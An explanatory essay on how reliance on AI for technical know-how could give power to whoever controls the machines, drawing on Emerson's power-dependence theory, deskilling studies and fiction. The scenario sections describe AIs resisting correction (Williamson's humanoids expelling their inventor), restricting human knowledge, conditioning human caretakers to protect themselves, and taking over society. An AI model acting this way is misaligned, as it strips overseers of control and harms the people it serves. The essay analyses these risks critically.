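# Human dependence on machines for technical knowledge and skills in futures of unequal power

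## Technical knowledge, dependence and power

Technical knowledge is the knowledge and skill needed to design, run, repair and improve the systems people depend on, such as waterworks, power grids and hospitals. Most people have little of it and rely on specialists. If advanced artificial intelligence took over the specialists' work, eventually there could be no human left who knew how to do it. Whoever controlled the machines would then have power over everyone else. The extent of that power would depend on what kind of knowledge people had lost, and on whether the machines or their owners still needed anything from people in return.

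A hypothetical town of 40,000 people gets its water from a single treatment plant. An AI system runs the plant, setting the chemical doses, scheduling the pumps and ordering parts. A local crew still replaces worn machinery, following the system's instructions through headsets. The last human operator retired fifteen years ago, and her drawings and operating manual are on a server at the town hall, where anyone may read them. When the price of water quadruples, the council wants to take back the plant but finds that nobody in town can run it.

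The town is dependent, meaning that it needs something another party controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere. If the same were true of research and infrastructure as a whole, the party in control would be the dominant party, either an AI system or a group of people who command AI systems.

### Why the manual is not enough

The town hall's server holds codified knowledge, which people have written down in texts, drawings, data or code. The retired operator also had tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody can write down in full and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that each kind depends on the other. A reader usually needs some tacit knowledge to use a set of instructions.

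Suppose a newcomer opens the manual after a storm. River water carries fine clay that will not settle by itself, so the plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together. The manual's table gives doses for different degrees of cloudiness, but it does not cover the water the storm has brought down. The old operator would have watched the clumps form in a beaker, judged them too loose and changed the dose. She would also have known that one gauge reads high in cold weather and that a certain valve sticks.

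She could have written down the gauge and the valve, but nobody asked her to, and there are always more such things than anyone has time to record. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide quotes, holds that no set of instructions can ever be complete, and that writing a complete one for every technique would cost too much anyway. Her judgement of the clumps would be harder to write down, because she may not know what she was looking at. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Ide also cites, thought that such an art passes on only "by example from master to apprentice", and that the apprentice picks up rules the master could not state.

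Ide grants that people can still acquire tacit skill without a teacher, by trial and error, but calls this an inefficient substitute for a mentor. At a waterworks, the errors can also make people ill. He cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American firm that closed its offices and later called its staff back. Younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback, and later wrote better code, than those who did not. This is decent evidence that working beside an expert speeds learning, but it doesn't show how long a determined town with a manual and no teacher would take to learn.

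Because tacit knowledge lives in particular people, it can spread only as fast as experts have time to teach it, and it can be lost even if every library survives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, whereas anyone with enough computing power can replicate an AI system. The know-how that the town needs to survive may therefore spread very easily among machines but hardly at all to people. The plant's AI system is a file of numbers, so its owner can start a second copy in the next town by the afternoon, but the council could not learn how to dose the water by reading that file.

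### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson made precise the question of how much power this gives the other party. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to the relation between two parties, although people tend to speak of it as something a person has. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom.

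On his definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals without B. The cost of the other route counts as well: a clean lake two hundred kilometres away does little for the town. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson then equates the one with the other, in both directions:

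- Power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The power in these equations is a potential, so the party that controls the plant has it even in years when it makes no demands. The power can also extend beyond the matter that gave rise to it. In one of Emerson's examples, someone who depends on another person for love and respect lets that person draw him into crime. A town that needs water might likewise make concessions over land or change how it votes.

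Emerson makes claims only about the direction of these effects and leaves their exact size to observation. The numbers here are therefore only illustrative, like the invented ones he uses on a scale of 1 to 5. The town's dependence might be 5, since everybody needs water and there is no other supply. The dominant party's dependence on the town might be 2, because the local crew still changes the pumps. The difference, which Emerson calls the power advantage, is 3. If robots then take over most of the crew's work, the dominant party's dependence falls to 1 and its advantage grows to 4, even though the townspeople have lost no skills and need no more water than before.

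Emerson's paper describes the same thing happening among children. A and B have only each other to play with, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A alone. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without any of the three understanding why. People could lose power over machines in the same way if something else arrives that does their job, even if the job is still vital. Emerson asks whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and he thinks the difficulty of replacing them is decisive.

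Machines still depend heavily on people, who build the power stations, make the chips and do the repairs. This will give people some power over AI systems as long as no AI is self-sufficient. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves if every human died. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies and states have served ordinary people tolerably well partly because they needed human labour, which has received around 60% of United States GDP for over a century. If that need shrank, people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power, a process the paper calls gradual disempowerment.

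The need for people in AI research is already changing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week outside investigation, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, and that human researchers were still in control. The 26% is Anthropic's own count, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the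 evidence METR had found most informative.

### What the weaker side can do

Emerson lists four changes that would make an unequal relation more equal. The weaker party can care less about what the other controls. It can find another source. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, which people often do by granting it status. Or it can close off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union and the employer can no longer make them compete with each other.

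A town cannot do much to reduce its need for water, but it can look for another way to get it. If twelve residents knew how to run the water plant, the town would have an alternative to the AI system, and the threat of a fourfold price rise would be weaker even if the town never used that alternative. The residents would also need spare parts, access to the building, and control of the software that opens the valves, but these would be of little use if no one knew how to run the plant.

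A dominant party would have a motive to keep people from learning to do without it. Emerson describes home builders who can borrow from only one loan agent and are therefore ready to welcome any new lender. He does not discuss how the agent might respond, but an agent who understood his position would have a similar motive to keep other lenders out. The dominant party's motive may be weak, though, because keeping people ignorant takes effort and a party that is already secure may gain very little by it.

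People also sometimes grow comfortable in an unequal relation by changing their values so that meeting a demand hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. The townspeople might come to see an interest in pumps as an odd hobby and the water bill as unavoidable. They would feel better but remain just as exposed to the next demand.

The theory has limits that matter here. Emerson based it mainly on research into small groups, though he meant it to apply more widely, and he assumed rather than measured that power equals dependence. His actors are persons or groups. An AI system is neither, so the theory applies to it only if the system has goals that others can help or hinder. The theory also fits force awkwardly. An army threatening a town has power over it, and the town could be said to depend on the army to be left alone, but that description adds little. Finally, the equations don't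 predict what a party will do once it needs nothing from the other. An AI system that no longer needed people would have one less reason to bargain with them or keep them fed, but it might still wish them well or leave them alone.

### Who the dominant party might be

It is unclear who raised the price of water in the town's story. A few people who own the AI system and take its profits may have done it, or the system may have acted on its own goals, without any human making the decision. Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate has often centred on power concentrating in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to also consider that much of it may pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general.

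A human ruling group drinks water and falls ill. It has reasons of its own to keep waterworks and hospitals going, at least the ones it uses. It may also want admiration, which Emerson notes is cheap to give and which many people prize highly, so its subjects have something to offer even when their labour is worth nothing. An AI system needs electricity, chips, cooling and repairs. It might have no use for admiration, and it would have a reason to supply drinking water only if people were still useful to it or if its goals included their welfare. (They might. A dominant party need not be a hostile one.)

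People who command AI systems also depend on them. If none of those people could check the systems' work or keep anything running without them, then by Emerson's equation the systems would have power over their commanders. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would prevent this, since AI labour may be too fast, too extensive and too complex for humans to follow. That is a forecast, and present evidence from AI research, where people still direct the work, does not settle it. Still, a small ruling group would probably be unwise to let its own members lose their technical knowledge, even if it allowed that loss among other people.

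### Restriction, neglect and drift

The town could have lost its operators in several ways. The dominant party may have barred residents from the plant and taken the manual off the server because it did not want them to learn. This is restriction, a deliberate limit on what people may learn or practise. Or the dominant party may have stopped paying for a training college because it no longer needed the graduates. This is neglect, the failure to fund human education because the dominant party gains nothing from it. Or the council may have saved money by leaving the apprentice's post empty, while school-leavers saw no future in waterworks and trained for something else. This is drift, the unintended loss of knowledge through the separate choices of learners, firms and states.

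Drift can occur without a dominant party. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could start it before machines can do the work. Once people expect a task to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skill at it and more reason to invest in AI. Human skill then declines, machines look better by comparison, and the expectation helps bring about the automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not measure it, but each step requires only that people act sensibly on what they foresee.

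Restriction, neglect and drift can look alike from outside, since each leaves the town with a manual, or the memory of one, and nobody who can run the plant. They would differ if a retired engineer from another region offered to teach the residents for free. Under restriction, the dominant party would stop her. Under neglect, it would let her teach, and pupils would come if lack of money was all that had kept them away. Under drift, she would also be free to teach but might have no pupils. Neglect can also turn into restriction, because a dominant party that had lost interest in training people could still object once a dozen of them had learned enough to run the plant without it.

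## Scenarios in which people are kept from technical knowledge or lose it

Writers have imagined people losing technical knowledge to machines for more than a century. In some scenarios a ruler forbids the knowledge, and in others people stop wanting it. The most detailed versions are short stories, and AI researchers and commentators have since added briefer ones. All of them are thought experiments, and none includes a probability. A story in which the machines break down is not evidence that real ones would, because the author chose the ending. But the scenarios help distinguish the ways people could lose knowledge and the reasons someone might want them to lose it.

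### Skills that die out without a ban

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines humanity living underground, each person alone in a room. The Machine supplies air, light, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Every room has a copy of the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press for any need. The Book codifies knowledge of how to use the Machine, but not how to repair it.

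In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people work on the Machine and committees administer it. Its designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only part of them. Over time, the better a worker knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Forster blames the desire for comfort. He says the Central Committee announced society's great changes but did not cause them.

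That need not have been fatal. Probably nobody today understands the whole of a national power grid, yet engineers still repair grids by combining what each of them knows. In the story, people can no longer do this. The music develops gasping noises and the bathwater starts to stink. People complain at first, then get used to it, as in Emerson's cost reduction. When the beds stop arriving, the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, the automatic repair system, admits that it too needs repair. As the light fades, the people of Sumatra are asked to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Then communications fail, then light and air, and the people underground die.

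This society also has bans. It kills infants who look likely to grow strong, and it requires a permit to visit the surface. When Kuno, a young man, climbs out through an old ventilation shaft, the Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means death in the outer air. Later the authorities abolish respirators, so nobody can go up. None of these rules forbids studying the Machine, so people lose the skill to repair it through drift, but the bans probably make the loss worse. Once the respirators are gone, lecturers on the sea compile their lectures from other people's lectures, and a famous speaker tells his audience to beware of first-hand ideas. People who have learned to distrust direct observation are poorly placed to find the cause of faults such as smelly bathwater.

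Kuno tells his mother that the Machine cannot run without people, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". The Machine fails before his guess can be tested.

Asimov's 1958 story *The Feeling of Power* describes a smaller loss of knowledge and its recovery. Earth is at war with the planet Deneb, and computers do the fighting on both sides. Computers have designed other computers for so long that the president asks how anyone could know how one works. People have also forgotten arithmetic, although nobody banned it, and a congressman has to check nine times seven on his pocket computer.

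Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby. By studying them, he learns to imitate their operations on paper. When asked to multiply 17 by 23, he multiplies 17 by 3 to get 51, then 17 by 2 to get 34. He writes the 34 under the 51, one place to the left, and adds them to get 391. The general watching him suspects a trick until Aub also multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly.

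The congressman learns the method in a week, and within a month Shuman, the programmer who discovered Aub, can do long division. Aub had old machines to study and working computers to check every answer against, which a town trying to take back its waterworks might not have. Asimov also chose one of the easiest kinds of technical knowledge to recover, because arithmetic consists of a few rules that anyone can write down, unlike the old plant operator's judgement of the clumps in her beaker.

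Aub and people like him gain no freedom from the recovery of hand calculation, which the government makes a secret project. A general calculates that a ship without a computer would take a fifth of the time to build and cost a tenth as much. He looks forward to manned missiles because he considers men more dispensable than computers. Aub kills himself. In Emerson's terms he had little power, since anyone who can learn his skill in a week can replace him.

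### Knowledge forbidden for people's own good

In Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (first printed in Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), the machines restrict people out of benevolence. They are humanoids, small black robots run by a single machine brain on a distant planet. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a war in which weapons based on his own discovery in physics ruined that planet. He gave them a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. By the time the story opens, no human controls them.

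The humanoids interpret guarding people from harm very broadly. They forbid science because laboratories can create danger. They don't need to forbid scholarship, because people see no point in it when the humanoids can answer any question. They consider driving too dangerous for humans and plan to put a humanoid in every car. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on robots in fiction, adds that they won't let the wife of the main character, Underhill, cook or even read. Underhill once studied engineering and hoped to build nuclear power plants. The humanoids clear out his workshop and offer him equipment for shaping soft plastic. They also rebuild his house with sliding doors that he can't open. People may still take up a hobby, play cards or walk in the park, with humanoids watching.

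Much of this happens with people's consent. The humanoids offer free trials, and Underhill's wife is delighted with hers. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. Later, the humanoids force brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis on people who remain unhappy.

When Sledge sees how miserable people have become, he tries to change the Prime Directive. But he had built the central brain to protect the Directive from human interference, so the humanoids remove him from the planet and keep everyone else away from it. They also treat anyone who has learned his branch of physics as especially in need of protection. The humanoids have no selfish aims, but their care for people leads them to keep people ignorant of how the machines work. This outcome depends on Williamson's assumption that nobody could revise the Directive once it was running, though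 another designer might have left a way to do so.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, seriously explored a similar idea in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). He described an "AI Nanny", a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. The AI Nanny would prevent the Singularity, the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than people, or at least delay it until humanity understood better how to make it go well. Goertzel suggested that people might come to want such a system as protection against dangerous uses of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He had already wondered in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) whether it might be the best path forward.

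According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the Nanny would be connected to a global surveillance network and would control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* adds that the Nanny would reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, and would hand over control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. Both provisions would have helped Sledge. But the Nanny would also prevent any technological development that would hinder it, which could include whatever people might need to switch it off.

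If humanity is to use the delay to understand advanced AI, some people must keep studying it while the Nanny stops anyone from building it. They could read and prove theorems, but they would gain little of the tacit knowledge that comes from making systems work. They might therefore be poorly equipped to judge the Nanny's successor when the time came to hand over control.

Other writers have doubted that the Nanny could be made safe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as reported on GreaterWrong, suggested that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems involved in building a "Friendly" AI, one that could be trusted with far greater powers. If they are right, the Nanny saves very little work, because anyone able to build it safely could almost build the Friendly AI it was supposed to delay. *First human upload as AI Nanny* accepts that some AI must monitor the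 world but regards Goertzel's version as too intelligent to control easily, so it looks for a simpler system that is closer to a human mind.

### Rulers who hold technology back

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarises twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the "gatekeeper" outcome, people create a superintelligent AI to prevent anyone from creating another, with as little interference as possible. Robots slightly below human level are everywhere, but technological progress has permanently stalled. In the "1984" outcome, a human surveillance state blocks progress and bans certain kinds of AI research.

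Ordinary people would not have to forget anything in either case. Under a gatekeeper, the residents of the town with the water plant could learn to run it, as long as they avoided research that might lead to a second superintelligence. How much else they had to avoid would depend on how broad the ruler made the ban. A state worried about secret AI research might well watch everyone who was good at programming.

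"Reversion" is a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. Humanity would lose a vast amount of knowledge, including nearly everything about electricity and computing. But people might understand the things they relied on, such as ploughs, wells and horses, better than most people today understand the things they rely on. They would depend less on anyone who controlled complex machinery, because they would have no such machinery. Losing advanced knowledge makes people dependent only if they keep relying on advanced systems.

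Conn's summaries of two other outcomes are less specific about technical knowledge. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A "zookeeper" is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Either ruler could allow people to study engineering or forbid it. The dictator's subjects might accept a ban as sensible, like its other rules. The zookeeper might not care what people studied, since they couldn't use it.

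In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer using the name A. Nobody suggested that an AI might keep a small human population as emergency caretakers, to repair its systems if something like a severe solar flare disabled its robots. The AI would shape their education and culture so that they never questioned the arrangement. It would have a reason to teach them technical skills, but too much conditioning might destroy the ability to improvise that it kept them for. The writer calls the essay "highly speculative", agrees that it is weak, and doesn't think an AI would need the caretakers.

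### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Who controls the machines | What people may not or cannot learn | Motive or cause | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* (Forster) | Committees in name, nobody in practice | How the whole Machine works and how to mend its repair system; the surface is off limits | Desire for comfort; no one intends the loss of skill | Exchange ideas, give lectures, tend small parts of the Machine |
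| *With Folded Hands* (Williamson) | One machine brain, beyond its inventor's control | Science, the use of tools, anything risky | Care for people, and then defence of the rule that requires it | Hobbies, cards, supervised walks |
| *The Feeling of Power* (Asimov) | A human government and its military | Arithmetic and computer design, until Aub's discovery | Convenience; no ban on learning, though the rediscovery becomes a state secret | Govern, program, fight a war |
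| Gatekeeper (Conn) | A superintelligent AI | How to build another superintelligence | Preventing a second superintelligence | Most things, without further technological progress |
| Benevolent dictator (Conn) | An AI | Depends on its rules | A well-run society, in most people's view | Live under strict rules |
| Zookeeper (Conn) | An all-powerful AI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Live as if in a zoo |
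| 1984 (Conn) | A human surveillance state | Certain kinds of AI research | Preventing superintelligence | Live under surveillance |
| Reversion (Conn) | Nobody, as there are no advanced machines | Advanced technology of all kinds | Preventing superintelligence | Live by simple technology |
| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | A mildly superhuman AI | Dangerous technologies, above all more powerful AI | Protecting people, perhaps only for a time | Prepare for a safer Singularity |
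| Caretakers (A. Nobody) | A superintelligent AI | Any way of life without the AI | Protecting the AI against disaster and rebellion | Maintain and repair its systems |

The Nanny and the humanoids restrict knowledge to protect people, while the AI in the caretaker essay does so to protect itself. The gatekeeper's motive is less clear, because preventing a second superintelligence could protect humanity from a dangerous machine or protect the first machine from a rival, and the people living under it might never learn which. Nobody restricts arithmetic in Asimov's story before Aub rediscovers it, or engineering in Forster's. The authors assume these motives, and a real AI may or may not have them.

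A ruler can ban the same knowledge to protect people or to protect itself. The humanoids would forbid Sledge's physics for either reason, since it could kill people and could also destroy the humanoids' central brain. A person living under such a ban could not easily tell which reason was the real one. The ruler's treatment of harmless knowledge that would make people less dependent might be more informative. A ruler who banned home laboratories but paid for classes in running the waterworks would look like a protector, while one who allowed fireworks but closed the classes would not.

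The retired engineer who offered the town free lessons would also fare differently in each scenario. The humanoids would not let her handle a wrench. Under Forster's Committee she could probably lecture on pumps, but her audience would find first-hand knowledge of them slightly disgusting. Asimov's generals would hire her but classify her notes.

Neglect is the main cause in hardly any of these scenarios. Williamson comes closest when he remarks that scholarship lapses because the humanoids have made it pointless, but people give it up themselves, and no one withdraws the money. The lack of stories about neglect is no reason to think it unlikely, since it would make a dull story and requires neither a surveillance network nor any fear of what people might learn.

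## How people lose skills when machines do the work

In Forster's and Asimov's stories, people have already lost their skills when the plot begins, so neither writer shows how a worker loses them after the machine arrives. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens to the operators of industrial plants, who watch while a computer runs the process and take over when something goes wrong.

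Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Suppose that, before the town's last water operator retired, the AI set the chemical dose on ordinary days and left only the storms to her. She had previously set the dose every day, and on the easy days, which were most of them, she learned what a small change does to the water. Without those days, she had less practice when a storm came, which was when she needed it most. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who takes over from a machine arguably needs more skill than average, because by then something is probably wrong with the process.

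An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a novice again. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from her own last correction. Her understanding of the process also fades, since people recall best what they use often. In Bainbridge's view, people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone won't replace it.

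Watching a machine do a job gives an operator little practice at doing it. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator may also miss a fault because the machine corrects for it until it no longer can. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the plant had been doing. An operator who steps in only when the machine's corrections fail doesn't know this, so she might do badly in an emergency even if she has kept all her skills.

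Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Owners may find this hard to accept, since they see little return on training when a plant almost never fails.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Former manual operators can lose their skills, which is called deskilling, while later operators who have only ever watched the machine never acquire them.

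To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after the machine arrives, whereas showing that people never acquired it requires comparing them with similar people who learned without the machine. If the town wanted to take back its plant, the former manual operator would probably relearn the work faster than the other operator could learn it, and she would at least know which skills she had lost.

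### Pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two practised flying at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

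The pilots could still steer well. As they approached the airport area with both systems off, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did worse when they had to work out where they were. Navigating by radio beacon instead of by computer, 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must climb away, and 3 descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one made no significant error. The pilots had lost track of the aircraft's position and of what came next, though nearly all could still tune the radios.

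The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and made instruments fail. When the airspeed readings went wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine manual control to suffer. It agrees with a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and mental calculation got much worse. If the same is true of other work, a water operator might still turn the valves competently years after she could no longer work out which one was causing the trouble.

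Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on only one occasion and had no earlier scores, so they can't show that these pilots had ever been better. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. Watching attentively may preserve some skill, but attentive pilots may also just be better pilots. The finding about steering also depends on the pilots having mastered steering before they began to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold if airlines cut training in steering.

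In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

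According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies before AI software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for three months. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the review notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or another trend could explain part of the drop. Its search found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

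A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

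| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, as one might expect if AI had no lasting effect.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when they did the unassisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. A habit of searching less of the screen could form and disappear quickly.

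The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than its size suggests. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have largely ignored it and kept searching for themselves, which would have given them little reason to lose the skill. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in spotting them. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times those at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), before any adjustment for differences between patients. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one remains possible.

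### Programmers and school pupils

The evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work for them is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to conditions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They had at most 35 minutes for the tasks, then all took a quiz without AI.

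The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15% than the 17% they state.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which someone supervising an AI programmer would need to do. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and probably learned from fixing them.

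Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped participants by how they used the assistant. Group averages ranged from 24% to 39% for those who had it write all the code, came to rely on it more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors. They ranged from 65% to 86% for those who asked only about concepts or asked for explanations along with the code, about as good as or better than the results of people without AI. But each group had only two to seven members, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

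The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. The programmers also didn't need to know Trio for a job. In the first two pilot rounds, 35% and then about 25% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the effect in ordinary lessons. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version built to act as a tutor, and some with neither.

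KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. Pupils with the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. The hints removed most of the harm but did not produce the better test results that a teacher would have expected from the practice scores. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Learners who can't tell that they are missing something are unlikely to make up for it on their own.

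Other experiments with AI tutors have been more encouraging. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given human tutors' hints. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help learners manage their own study if it is designed to withhold answers and make them reflect on their strategy. In both designs, the learner still has to do the step that teaches the skill.

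*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments suggesting that working with AI can also make people less willing to try. The researchers recruited 1,222 adults online, gave some of them an AI assistant and removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of those problems, and the others solved 74%. This comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people beforehand to avoid this, and the gap shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for the others. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

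These people can't have lost the skill in Bainbridge's sense, because nobody forgets fractions in ten minutes. They had practised less, and some had less patience. In the first and third experiments, those who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so working alone feels harder. But the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and a worker whose job was at stake might not give up so easily. The tests also came immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next morning.

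In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and they did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. These participants, too, chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference, but the result is consistent with the Turkish one. It also suggests a practical weakness in hint-giving tutors, since pupils who are required to use one in class can still ask another chatbot for the answer at home.

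### Go and chess

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet many people still study chess. In Go, machines may even have improved human play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined professional players' moves and found that their decisions improved after programs appeared that could beat any human. It links the improvement to players trying moves outside the traditional repertoire. Some of the improvement could come from memorising the programs' moves, but Bainbridge's argument would predict a decline if a superior machine were enough to make people lose a skill.

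Her argument depends on the machine taking over the practice, which a Go program doesn't do. A waterworks exists to produce water, and if a machine produces it, the customers don't care that the operator has stopped learning. A game of Go has no product that a machine could supply instead. A player who lets a program choose his moves is cheating if he does it in a tournament, and at home he only spoils his own game. Players therefore keep making their own decisions and can consult the program afterwards.

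Game players also get unusually good feedback. A program can point to the move that lost the game and show a better one, while a water treatment operator may never find out whether a different dose would have worked. Players want to be good at the game for its own sake, or for prizes and status. Many workers also take pride in their skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

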